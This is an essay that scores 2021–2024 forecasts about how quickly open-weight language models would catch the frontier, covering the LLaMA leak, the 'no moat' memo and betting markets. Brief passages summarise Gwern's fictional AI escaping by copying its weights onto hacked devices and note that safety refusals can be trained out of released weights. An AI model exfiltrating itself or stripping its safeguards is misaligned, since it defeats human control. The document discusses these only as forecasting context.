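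| Front-runners stay more than two years ahead of the rest | None given | Newcomers have caught up within months | Failed | Not possible |
| Open diffusion shrinks substantially after five years | Over 50% | The period begins in December 2027 | Not yet due | Not yet possible |

The forecast about the top three developers has the best support. In 2022 even the most secretive laboratories published the size and training settings of their models, and all nine of Cottier's cases included these details. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size and training method. OpenAI moved toward openness with gpt-oss in 2025, as Google did with its Gemma models, but neither company has released the weights of its strongest model. Google's case is slightly less clear because LaMDA and PaLM were already closed when Cottier wrote, so Google had little left to withdraw.

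The claim that a developer near the frontier would keep releasing models covers another year, so it could still fail if the last such developer stopped. Whether at least one developer has stayed within a year of the frontier at every point since 2022 depends on how one measures the lag.

The claim about demand is harder to judge because it is about motives. A company may release the same model to help researchers, weaken a competitor or attract engineers, so we cannot infer the motive from the release alone. If we count the continued releases as confirmation, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, but nobody has tested Cottier's explanation for them.

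The three provisional scores average 0.10, compared with 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time. That is a good start, but the forecasts about Google and about the top three overlap, so the scores reflect fewer than three independent tests.

### The two-year gap

Cottier's assumption that only the front-runners could build a state-of-the-art model within two years turned out to be wrong. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, only months after OpenAI had introduced the first model of that kind. A narrower assumption about universities and volunteer groups may still be true, since none of them has trained a frontier model from scratch by itself.

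He had reasoned from GPT-3 that computing would remain the greatest barrier and that future leading models would be at least as hard to copy. An OpenAI employee held a similar view, telling Shevlane that training runs might cost billions of dollars within five or ten years and that a few companies and governments would probably have a large defensible advantage in at least some areas.

Cottier's evidence suggests why GPT-3 was a poor guide. Meta took only about 78 days to get from the start of the OPT project to a trained model, so most of the 23 months had passed before the project began. GPT-3 had also arrived about 11 months earlier than computing trends suggested, and other laboratories were slow to see its importance. The delay therefore included the time rivals took to decide to build such a model, as well as the time they needed to build it. Once the industry knew that large language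 models were worth the money, developers no longer needed time to be convinced. This probably explains much of the error, but not all of it, because newcomers also had to find the money and the chips.

Followers could also build more cheaply than leaders. Rethink Priorities estimated that the cost of GPT-3's final training run fell about sevenfold in two years. In 2022 DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text, and Cottier calculated that correcting this would cut the computing needed for a GPT-3 equivalent by another factor of three. He accounted for such savings when considering who could copy an old model, but still expected the gap at the frontier to stay wide.

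GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up Zhipu, came closest to being an open equal of GPT-3 in 2022, a sign that challengers might come from China. Rethink Priorities judged it probably better than GPT-3, though Cottier had spent only about two hours on it. Users apparently needed approval to download the model.

The mistake barely affects his forecasts for the years before 2028, because a smaller gap makes it easier for somebody to stay within a year of the frontier. It matters more for his forecast that open diffusion will then shrink. He described two ways this could happen. The first is that the leaders pull so far ahead that nobody can replicate their work, which looks much less likely than it did in 2022 because open-weight models are a few months behind. The forecast now depends mostly on the second, that developers decide release has become too dangerous.

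## 2021 to 2022: scenarios built around a few secretive developers

Cottier based his forecasts on existing models. Other writers of the period used stories and hypothetical cases to picture AI far more capable than GPT-3. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, wrote a future history of 2022 to 2026. The essayist Gwern wrote a short story about an AI that escapes from its developer. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the time, asked what an imaginary leading AI company should do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could wipe out humanity, described in an online chat who might build such an AI and how soon others would have it too.

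All four expected very few developers to have the strongest AI at first. Only Yudkowsky discussed developers publishing their models, and he argued against it.

### The vignette method

Kokotajlo (2021) wrote *What 2026 looks like* one year at a time, starting with the most realistic history of 2022 he could manage, then writing 2023 as if that history had happened, and so on to 2026. He complained that most stories start from an ending and arrange events to reach it. He also thought discussions of AI were too abstract, and that writing a concrete example could show its author that something was more or less plausible than it had seemed.

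The probability of the whole story is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(story) = P(2022) × P(2023 | 2022) × … × P(2026 | 2022 to 2025)

The vertical bar means "given that". If each year's events had a 60 per cent chance given the years before, the five years together would have a chance of 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. Kokotajlo knew this and expected the real world to diverge quickly from his version. He challenged anyone who criticised him for the divergence to produce a vignette from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate.

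The method also carries omissions forward. If an author's scenario for 2022 includes no organisation that gives strong models away, her 2023 will have no start-ups that depend on such models, and her 2024 will have no government that must decide whether to restrict them. By 2026, that one omission will have made her story differ from reality in a dozen places.

### Kokotajlo's four giants

In *What 2026 looks like*, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have gigantic models by 2022, trained on images and video as well as text. By 2023 the largest models take a year and hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and use a significant share of the output of Nvidia and other chipmakers. Customers pay for chatbots, start-ups build apps on the big models, and the revenue covers the cost of training within a year or so. Kokotajlo does not rank the four companies or specify a lag between them.

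He does describe a gap between the giants and everyone else. By 2026 his internet has split into territories belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, each with its own censorship and propaganda. Training the models that run these systems is expensive, so small businesses use Google's and accept the politics that come with them. The Mormons build an alternative called the Christian Coalition, with its own email, social network and news service, but its AI is "years behind the state of the art". The project has little money or technical talent, and it runs smaller, older models. Kokotajlo doesn't say whether the Mormons trained, bought or downloaded them.

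The main text comes no closer to open weights than this. Nobody in it releases, leaks or replicates a leading model. In 2026 users can download a new version of a gaming companion every month, but Kokotajlo never suggests that they can alter its weights.

Kokotajlo's own figures were a reason to expect other groups to copy large models. In his story, training a large model in 2025 takes a tenth of the computing it took in 2020, and computing costs a tenth as much. Rethink Priorities estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million. After a hundredfold fall, repeating it would cost about $120,000, which many universities and volunteer groups could afford. Kokotajlo used the falling cost to explain why the giants' products improved, but he did not ask who else could afford to train a model.

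### Gwern's national laboratory

Gwern wrote *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* to help readers imagine a sudden AI takeover that used only techniques known in 2022. The story takes place in "20XX", so it makes no dated forecasts. A researcher at MoogleBook, an invented technology giant, starts a routine experiment and goes out to the bars. The experiment produces an AI that comes to suspect it is Clippy, a fictional AI that takes over the world, and starts behaving like Clippy.

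The strongest model in the story belongs to a US national laboratory. Its builders have split it into many weaker parts that communicate in readable language, so people can check what it is doing. MoogleBook's runaway model is about a hundredth the size of the laboratory's. A treaty, the Taipei Entente, requires developers to report any training run above 50,000 petaflop-days (about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 14 times GPT-3's total). The researcher stays below the limit partly because a larger run would need a month's notice and an ethics board's approval.

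Governments chose that threshold to prevent a repeat of a past disaster involving FluttershAI, a model trained by crowdsourcing. This is the only sign in the story that people outside the big institutions can build something powerful. Gwern doesn't say whether anyone published FluttershAI's weights.

Clippy's weights leak when it copies them to a poorly secured server. The file is 50 terabytes, about 200 times the size that Seger and colleagues gave for a typical model in 2023, but too small to trigger MoogleBook's alarms. Within days, copies are running on about a billion hacked devices. Research in the story is still quite open. The MoogleBook researcher is revising a paper for reviewers, and colleagues in Europe have posted a preprint that might have warned him. Companies share their ideas but keep their models private, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

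### Karnofsky's nearcast

In *AI strategy nearcasting*, Karnofsky (2022) proposed answering questions about AI strategy as if the decisive events would happen in a world much like today's. He compared this to estimating who would win an election if it were held today, which is easier than predicting the result of the actual election. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later, but thought people would learn from repeated attempts.

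Karnofsky's nearcast follows Magma, an imaginary company taken from an earlier analysis by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build transformative AI, by which he meant AI that could greatly speed up science and technology. His *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) starts from the same premise. Magma can delay deployment by 6 to 24 months to make its AI safer without a competitor deploying something similar first, perhaps because it has better funding, algorithms or staff, or because its closest competitors are just as cautious. Karnofsky didn't say how many competitors Magma has.

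In this scenario, capability spreads either when other developers build their own systems or when hackers steal Magma's weights. Karnofsky therefore wanted strong security and "selective information sharing", in which Magma tells careful companies things it keeps from careless ones. He also imagined an international agency that would monitor AI projects and press governments to stop dangerous ones.

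Karnofsky doesn't consider a rival that gives its model to everyone in either the post that introduces Magma or the one on deployment. He comes closest in a footnote to the deployment post, where he mentions that training a model to refuse dangerous requests might be easy, but that others could probably train the refusals out again, which anyone with the weights can do.

The omission affects Karnofsky's advice more than his story. An agency that monitors companies cannot monitor everyone who has downloaded a model, and Magma gains little by keeping a secret from careless developers if a competitor publishes a comparable model. Part of the plan would still be useful after an open release. Karnofsky wanted Magma to use its lead to find and fix security holes before dangerous systems could exploit them. If open-weight models trail the leader by five months, defenders have a short but useful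 five months to do this.

### Yudkowsky's case for closing early

Yudkowsky gave the most explicit timetable in a September 2021 chat. MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, later published the transcript. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived in a world like that of 2021, he expected DeepMind to build it first. Unless China, France or someone else stole the code immediately, another group would have AGI within a year. If that group was Anthropic, it might choose not to make its system more powerful. After two years the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, "home hobbyists" and intelligence agencies that stole from one another. He did not see how humanity could survive after that.

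Yudkowsky described publication as a series of steps, from a quiet internal result to a demonstration, a paper, the code and finally the model itself. Each step reduces the time others need to catch up and earns the researcher more prestige. He therefore wanted laboratories, especially DeepMind, to let people keep discoveries secret without losing pay or promotion. He thought "open AI" sounded like the worst possible strategy.

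Bostrom had thought in 2017 that a project might publish freely for years and stop at the appropriate time. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that if a laboratory waits until AGI is obviously close, nearly everything a competitor needs will already be public, and the competitor will need only about three more months. He also doubted that ordinary company secrecy would work, because if 150 employees know an idea, some of them will mention it in casual conversation.

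Unlike the other three, Yudkowsky did not expect secrecy to last. He recommended it because he thought the technology would otherwise spread even faster. He also thought it would gain a couple of years at most, which would save no one unless researchers found a way to make AGI safe in that time.

### Why secrecy looked like the natural assumption

When Kokotajlo published his vignette, the evidence supported his forecast. GPT-3 was more than a year old and still available only through OpenAI's API. EleutherAI's best public model, GPT-J, had about 6 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. If the next models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, as he expected, EleutherAI could hardly keep up using donated processors.

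Companies that could afford such models would also want to recover their training costs. Kokotajlo's giants do this by charging customers, which would be harder if anyone could download the model and run it for free. Karnofsky also worried about commercial pressure, but because it could lead companies to deploy too early. Neither considered that a company with another source of income could gain by giving a model away, even though Kokotajlo's four giants included Facebook, which makes its money from advertising.

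Fear of misuse was another reason to expect secrecy. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 because of it, and in Kokotajlo's story governments and political campaigns use large models for propaganda. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky feared that humans would lose control of the world. A writer who thinks a model could cause that will find it hard to imagine a responsible company posting it online, and may overlook the possibility that an irresponsible company would.

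The assumption was weaker by August 2022, when Karnofsky began his series, because OPT-175B and BLOOM had appeared. Neither model matched GPT-3, so he could reasonably have judged that such projects would not affect who reached transformative AI first. But they showed that organisations with millions of dollars to spend wanted to publish large models.

### The four pictures and the world of 2026

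| Stated or implied claim | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: a few large companies have the strongest models and sell access to them | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, and all three keep the weights of their best models | Held |
| Kokotajlo: groups outside the big companies run models that are years behind | In early 2026 anyone could download a model four to six months behind | Failed |
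| Gwern: a national laboratory has the largest model | Companies have the strongest publicly known models | No date to score |
| Gwern: a treaty requires developers to report large training runs | No such treaty exists | No date to score |
| Karnofsky: the leader can wait 6 to 24 months without a competitor deploying similar AI | He assumed this for the sake of argument | Not scored |
| Yudkowsky: others have AGI a year after the first developer, and hobbyists begin to get it after two | Nobody has built AGI in his sense | Not yet due |

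Kokotajlo deserves credit for the first of these. In August 2021 it was far from obvious that language models would earn enough to pay for training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, or that the companies behind them would stay ahead for five years. He missed some of the companies, including Anthropic, which was only months old when he wrote, and DeepSeek, which did not yet exist.

His second claim needs a qualification. A small organisation in 2026 may still run an old or small model because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, but it no longer has to. The Mormons in the story could have downloaded a recent model and fine-tuned it on their own texts, though paying for the computers to run it would have been their main problem.

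Yudkowsky's timetable is about AGI, but it fits GPT-3 well. DeepMind had a better model seven months after GPT-3, and Meta had a rough copy after 23 months. BLOOM, a weaker model that hobbyists could download, came out after 26 months. Yudkowsky could not have based his numbers on these cases, because DeepMind's model was still secret when he spoke and the other two did not exist yet. His two years look too long for later models, since DeepSeek published a reasoning model within months of OpenAI's first.

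He was less accurate about how capability spread. He emphasised theft and the gradual leaking of ideas. He knew that developers could release models, but he didn't predict that well-funded companies would keep doing so as a strategy. His argument about closing early is hard to test. Leading laboratories began to withhold technical details around 2023, and open-weight models kept pace. He would have expected this if the essentials were already public, but competitors may equally have worked out the missing parts themselves.

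Later scenario writers gave the leader a smaller advantage than Karnofsky had. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a 2025 plan, also uses the fictional company Magma but puts it only "within a few months of the frontier". In *AI 2027*, whose lead author was Kokotajlo, the leader's competitors start 3 to 9 months behind.

### Kokotajlo marks his own work

The 2021 vignette is well regarded. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that a reader who missed the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Alexander also worked on *AI 2027*, so this is a friendly judgement. But Kokotajlo has since gone through the vignette with an interviewer from the magazine Asterisk, and his answers support much of it.

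In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed the story year by year with Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote it. They agreed that he had correctly predicted AI companies' revenue, the fight between the United States and China over chips, and the move from chatbots to models that reason at length and then to agents that carry out tasks. He had wrongly expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 and had underestimated how many people would use chatbots. He thought he had "basically missed" on propaganda, though he was unsure how much of it goes unnoticed.

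Neither speaker in the interview mentioned open-weight models. Chinese models came up only once, when Collier said their political opinions resemble those of Western models. The interview therefore doesn't show what Kokotajlo believed about openness in 2021, and the good marks his forecasts received were for other subjects.

Openness is relevant to one mistake they discussed. Kokotajlo had expected political factions to retreat into separate systems, each with its own AI. He suggested that this did not happen on the scale he had imagined because technology companies stopped taking sides so openly, and some moved to the right. Open-weight models removed one obstacle in his scenario, since a faction no longer had to choose between Google's politics and an AI that was years out of date. The separate systems still did not spread as he had expected, so a shortage of good models evidently did not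 hold them back. His explanation, that demand was weaker than he had thought, is therefore the better one.

He had addressed the question once before, in an October 2023 comment under the vignette. There he reconsidered his prediction that competition would push companies to let chatbots talk freely about their feelings and opinions. He now expected a handful of big companies to control the best models and to resist that pressure together. He wrote that smaller models would serve dissatisfied users but would always be worse, and that most people would use the best models most of the time.

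This is a forecast about the world outside the big companies, and its central claim has held so far, because the strongest model has always been closed. It is only weak evidence of what he thought in 2021, because he wrote it after Meta's first LLaMA models had leaked. It also concerns the typical user, and someone who wants a chatbot with fewer restrictions, or wants to misuse one, may be content with a model that is six months old.

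## 2023: the LLaMA leak and the claim that closed labs had no lasting advantage

### A week of restricted access

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They were fairly small for the time, but Meta had trained them on an unusually large amount of text. In Meta's own tests, the 13B version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size. Meta published the code but gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that Meta described the release as "further democratizing access" to AI research.

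The restriction lasted a week. On 3 March someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread by BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. One person asked Meta to add the link to the company's own code page.

Before the LLaMA leak, no publicly downloadable model had matched GPT-3 in the 33 months since its release. Cottier had named Meta as a company that might spread such capabilities on purpose, but the leak violated Meta's terms. The leaked model was soon out of date, because OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 on 14 March.

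In June, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk and what it would change now that anyone could get LLaMA. They feared spam, fraud, malware and harassment, much the same misuses that OpenAI had worried about in 2019.

### Alpaca, Vicuna and the price of imitation

LLaMA could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Students and hobbyists soon gave it that training, using two techniques that made large models manageable on ordinary computers.

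A technique called quantisation stores each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks the 13B model from about 26 gigabytes to 6.5, which fits on a good laptop. By 18 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had LLaMA running at a useful speed on a MacBook.

The other, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, makes fine-tuning cheaper. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If *W* is a square table of weights with *d* rows and *d* columns, LoRA trains a tall, thin table *B* (*d* rows, *r* columns) and a short, wide table *A* (*r* rows, *d* columns), and then uses

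*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, there are 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers to train, 256 times fewer than the full 4,096² (about 16.8 million). People could share the small correction file separately from Meta's weights and add one correction on top of another.

The data was cheap too, because it came from OpenAI's models. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. The Stanford team behind Alpaca paid to use OpenAI's API to generate 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers, and the university researchers behind Vicuna collected about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

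| Model | Released in 2023 | Reported cost | Quality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 13 March | Under $600, including data | Five of its student authors compared its answers with those of an OpenAI model, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 to 89 |
| Vicuna (13B) | 30 March | About $300 | GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions and gave Vicuna over 90 per cent of ChatGPT's total |
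| Koala (13B) | 3 April | About $100 | People preferred its answers to ChatGPT's, or had no preference, more than half the time |

These costs leave out the most expensive step, training the underlying LLaMA model. Meta reported using about 135,000 hours of graphics-processor time to train the 13B version. At $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $200,000, nearly 700 times what Vicuna's developers spent.

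The three quality tests had a similar weakness, because they measured whether an answer pleased a judge, who might not notice that a fluent answer was wrong. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, several of whom had built Koala, examined this problem in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* in May 2023. They fine-tuned models of various sizes on ChatGPT's outputs, and crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge and programming, the fine-tuned models had closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. Adding more imitation data barely helped, but starting from a larger base model improved the results.

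Open developers still needed someone to pay for better base models. On 18 July Meta released Llama 2. This time anyone who accepted the licence could get the weights, and most companies could use them commercially. The largest version scored about 69 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 86.4 per cent for GPT-4.

### "We have no moat"

Between the leak and Llama 2, a Google engineer, Luke Sernau, made the boldest forecast of the year about open models. His memo circulated inside Google in early April, according to Fortune (2023), which named him as the author. Someone then shared it on a public chat server, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May for the research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. "Moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's term for a business's protection from competitors. Sernau thought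 the compute moat Shevlane had described around GPT-3 no longer protected anyone.

He gave no dates or probabilities. He wrote that Google's models were still slightly better in quality but that the gap was "closing astonishingly quickly". He considered the best open models already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT, and expected open alternatives to surpass OpenAI's models eventually unless the company changed its approach. He also said open developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

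Sernau's argument about speed relied on LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Because these additions can be combined, thousands of people can each improve a small model a little, and everyone can keep the results. A company that trains a new giant model from scratch discards these improvements. Sernau concluded that many quick improvements to a small model would eventually outweigh the advantage of size.

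He therefore predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free, unrestricted one was about as good, and he said Google should not expect to catch up. He named Meta as the one clear winner, since outsiders were improving its architecture for free. He cited image generation as a precedent, arguing that Stable Diffusion's open weights had attracted so many tools and add-ons that OpenAI's DALL-E was becoming irrelevant. He admitted that it "remains to be seen" whether language models would go the same way.

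Sernau also doubted that secrecy could work, partly because Google's researchers kept leaving for competitors and taking their knowledge with them. Yudkowsky had similarly said that employees talk, but he concluded that laboratories should keep secrets better. Sernau advised Google to publish the weights of its smaller models, which it began to do with Gemma in 2024.

### The replies

In *Leaked Google document*, Willison (2023) called the memo the most interesting writing about language models he had seen in a while. Patel and Ahmad said that they and the researchers they had asked disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, believed the memo was genuine but rejected its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had predicted in March that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

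The imitation study appeared three weeks after the memo and undermined the memo's main evidence, which was comparisons like those for Vicuna and Koala. Sernau himself had called Vicuna's method "suspect". If fine-tuning mostly transfers style, stacking many fine-tuning updates will not give a model the knowledge that a larger base model has.

Another objection was that closed models kept improving. Someone posting on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, predicted that the best closed models would stay meaningfully ahead in 2024 and beyond. The French start-up Mistral had promised an open model as good as GPT-4 during 2024, but GPT-4 dated from early 2023, so an open model could match it and still be well behind what OpenAI was selling by then.

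### Right about the gap, wrong about the customers

| Sernau's claim | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Capability* | | |
| The best open models are already about as good as ChatGPT | In 2023 they came close in preference tests but not in tests of knowledge and programming | Mixed |
| The gap is closing quickly | The lag was 33 months for GPT-3, 16 months for GPT-4 and about four to six months in early 2026 | Held |
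| Open models will overtake closed ones | Closed models still lead | Has not happened; no date |
| Quick work on small models will beat giant ones | Companies at the frontier spend far more on computing than in 2023 | Failed |
| *Commerce* | | |
| People will not pay for a restricted model if a free one is comparable | Closed laboratories earn billions of dollars a quarter, though many companies also use open-weight models | Failed |
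| Meta is the clear winner | Chinese companies lead in open-weight models | Failed |

Sernau's best forecast was about the gap between open and closed models, but he misjudged how it would close. Open-weight models caught up because wealthy companies trained new base models and gave them away, the approach he had called "the hard path". Volunteers' corrections to a leaked model played a small part. Training the largest models has also become more expensive. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British officials, forecasts that the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

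The commercial forecast was wrong by a wide margin. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter. Both companies restrict what people may do with their best models.

Sernau predicted only that people would not pay when the free alternative was comparable. One could argue that this condition was never met, because the best closed model has always been somewhat better, but that reading makes the prediction hard to test. By 2026 anyone could download a model far better than the GPT-4 that customers had paid for in 2023, and plenty of ordinary work doesn't need the latest model. People still paid for closed models, probably in part because running a large model yourself requires expensive hardware and someone to maintain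 it.

Some customers behaved as Sernau expected. In November 2026 The Record described a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, which found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough, the same advantages Sernau had listed. Its examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Demand for AI grew so much that open-weight models could win many users while the closed laboratories' sales multiplied.

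Revenue alone doesn't prove that these companies have a moat in Buffett's sense, which is about lasting profits. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue. Sernau was wrong that customers would leave, but he may still be right that neither Google nor OpenAI has a moat.

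### Betting on an open GPT-4

Two Metaculus questions used GPT-4 as the benchmark for open models. Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) opened on 28 September 2023 and asked whether a model at least as good as the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download before 1 January 2025. The question resolved Yes on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4*, which gave open developers until 2027, also resolved Yes.

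Both questions ended with a community forecast of 99 per cent. By then forecasters knew the answer or nearly knew it, so the figures can't be scored as predictions made in 2023.

Forecasters were much more doubtful that open models would reach the frontier itself. The Metaculus question *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* covered several years. The answer for 2024 was No. In late 2024 the community gave a 15 per cent chance for 2025, 25 per cent for 2026 and 30 per cent for 2028. If "frontier" means the best publicly known model, the answer for both 2025 and 2026 was also No. The Brier scores are then 0.02 and 0.06, which are good, although the 2025 forecast was made only weeks in advance. The difference between the questions fits the Manifold argument about a moving target.

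The rules for deciding whether an open model had matched GPT-4 varied a good deal. Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024* required a score of 86.4 per cent. One commenter pointed out that a 13B model had technically reached this already, because its developers had deliberately trained it on reworded test questions to show how easily a benchmark can mislead. The question's creator counted leaked weights as open, since the aim was to track how far a dangerous capability could spread. Kokotajlo replied that this made the question much the same as his own on whether a model as good as GPT-4 would be available for download by the end of 2024.

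Manifold's *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4* instead used AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges which of two answers is better, so it had the same weakness as Vicuna's test. Traders also asked which version of GPT-4 the question meant, since OpenAI kept updating the model. Another Manifold question required an open model to win on "at least X" major benchmarks, with X to be specified later, and ended without a result.

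Even precise rules for resolving a forecast could not always be followed exactly. Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* required a higher average than GPT-4's on three benchmarks, with a few worked examples in each prompt. Meta had published no score for Llama 3.1 405B on one benchmark because of possible contamination, and its scores on the other two came from prompts without examples. On those two, Llama averaged 92.8 per cent and GPT-4 91.4. The question resolved Yes, with Llama's higher rating in users' blind comparisons as further support. The decision was reasonable, but someone who insisted on the original wording could have disputed it.

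### Five British scenarios for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030 in preparation for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. They first appeared that October in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) then scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on several scales, including how capable the best AI was and how widely people could access it.

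| Scenario | Capability | Access | Place of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | Open-source developers produce the breakthrough |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | Technology giants control access, and smaller developers lack computing power |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | Open-source developers compete with big companies and start-ups |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | Open models are nowhere near the leading system |
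| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | Big companies lead, but slow progress lets smaller developers catch up |

Open models are central to two of the five scenarios. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers combine existing systems into autonomous agents in the late 2020s, with few safeguards. Cyberattacks become more frequent and severe, and by 2030 intelligence services learn that terrorists are trying to make biological weapons with these tools. In the "Wild West", the models are less capable but come from so many places that the authorities can't keep up with fraud and other crimes. Authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models.

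The Office said the scenarios were not predictions, so giving two of the five to open models did not mean a 40 per cent chance. On balance, the experts it consulted thought open-source models would not catch up with the leading laboratories, because training costs were rising and universities and volunteers could not pay them. They made an exception for Meta, which had the money to compete and was still releasing models. Their view has held in the strict sense that a closed model still leads. But they expected the main challengers to be large American companies, with Amazon and Apple as possible new entrants, and did not foresee DeepSeek.

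By 2026 the "Wild West" scenario had proved more accurate about who would release models, because Chinese companies had been publishing strong open-weight models since January 2025. Autonomous agents had also arrived, several years earlier than in the "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scenario, but closed laboratories led in building them.

The Office rewrote its scenarios in June 2026, when it put the lag at around three months. Only one of the five new scenarios, Open Frontier, gives open models a leading role. It replaces the "Wild West" scenario and has a capability score of 1 instead of 3, because it assumes that AI progress slows after 2028. The Office reasoned that slower progress makes it easier for open developers to catch up and makes a lag of the same length matter less. In another scenario, Transformation Economy, progress continues and open-weight models fall 18 months behind.

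That is plausible, but the Office acknowledged that the gap had shortened while progress was rapid. Its 2023 scenarios included one in which the most capable AI was also open. Its 2026 scenarios include none, although open models were much closer to the frontier by then.

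## 2024: Meta's forecast of convergence and Aschenbrenner's forecast of divergence

In the summer of 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Mark Zuckerberg made opposite forecasts about open models. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June. He expected the best closed models to pull far ahead of any that people could download. Zuckerberg published the letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on 23 July, the day Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. He expected open models to catch up with closed ones and then become the industry standard.

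### Zuckerberg and the example of Linux

Zuckerberg thought AI would develop in a similar way to operating systems. Large computer companies had once each developed a closed version of Unix, an older system than Linux. Linux was cheaper and anyone could change it, and so many people improved it that it eventually did more than any closed version of Unix. Zuckerberg wrote that Llama 2 had been comparable only to an older generation of models, but that Llama 3.1 competed with the best. He expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025, and thought most developers would now begin to use mainly open models.

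Zuckerberg said Meta would fund this because he did not want a competitor to control Meta's AI the way Apple had for years controlled what Meta's apps could do on an iPhone. He also expected other companies that used Llama to build tools and tune chips for it, which would benefit Meta. He thought sharing Llama would do Meta little harm, because competition was too close for any single model to give its owner a big advantage for long, and because Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not make its money by selling access to models. The 2021 and 2022 scenarios had left out this commercial motive.

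The comparison with Linux has a weakness. Programmers' fixes to Linux accumulate, but the imitations of ChatGPT had shown that fine-tuning can't take the place of a better base model. Zuckerberg's forecast therefore depended on Meta, or another equally rich company, continuing to pay for new models and give them away.

### Aschenbrenner and the locked laboratory

Aschenbrenner agreed that open models were good in 2024. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that this was because the leading laboratories used to publish their methods, which they had since stopped doing. He expected "far more divergence ahead", including between closed and open models, within a couple of years.

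Aschenbrenner thought secrecy would matter more because developers were running out of text. He noted in *From GPT-4 to AGI* that Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a large public collection of web pages held perhaps 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. He argued that laboratories would need new methods to keep improving their models, such as letting a model practise on hard problems and learn from its mistakes. He expected any company that found such a method to keep it secret, which would give open developers "a much harder time competing".

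His numbers show how large a gap he had in mind. He estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 10⁰·⁵, or about 3.2, every year, and that the computing used to train leading models grew by the same factor. Multiplied together, these gave a tenfold yearly increase in what he called effective compute. A developer *m* months behind on both would therefore fall short of the leader by a factor of

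10^(*m*/12)

A developer two years behind the leader would fall short by a factor of 100, or by a factor of 10 if it had the leader's hardware and only its algorithms were two years old. Aschenbrenner thought secret algorithms alone could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing, and he expected the computers for the largest models to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He expected only about two or three developers to remain at the front. Open models would "lag a couple years behind", though he thought they would still help spread the benefits of AI.

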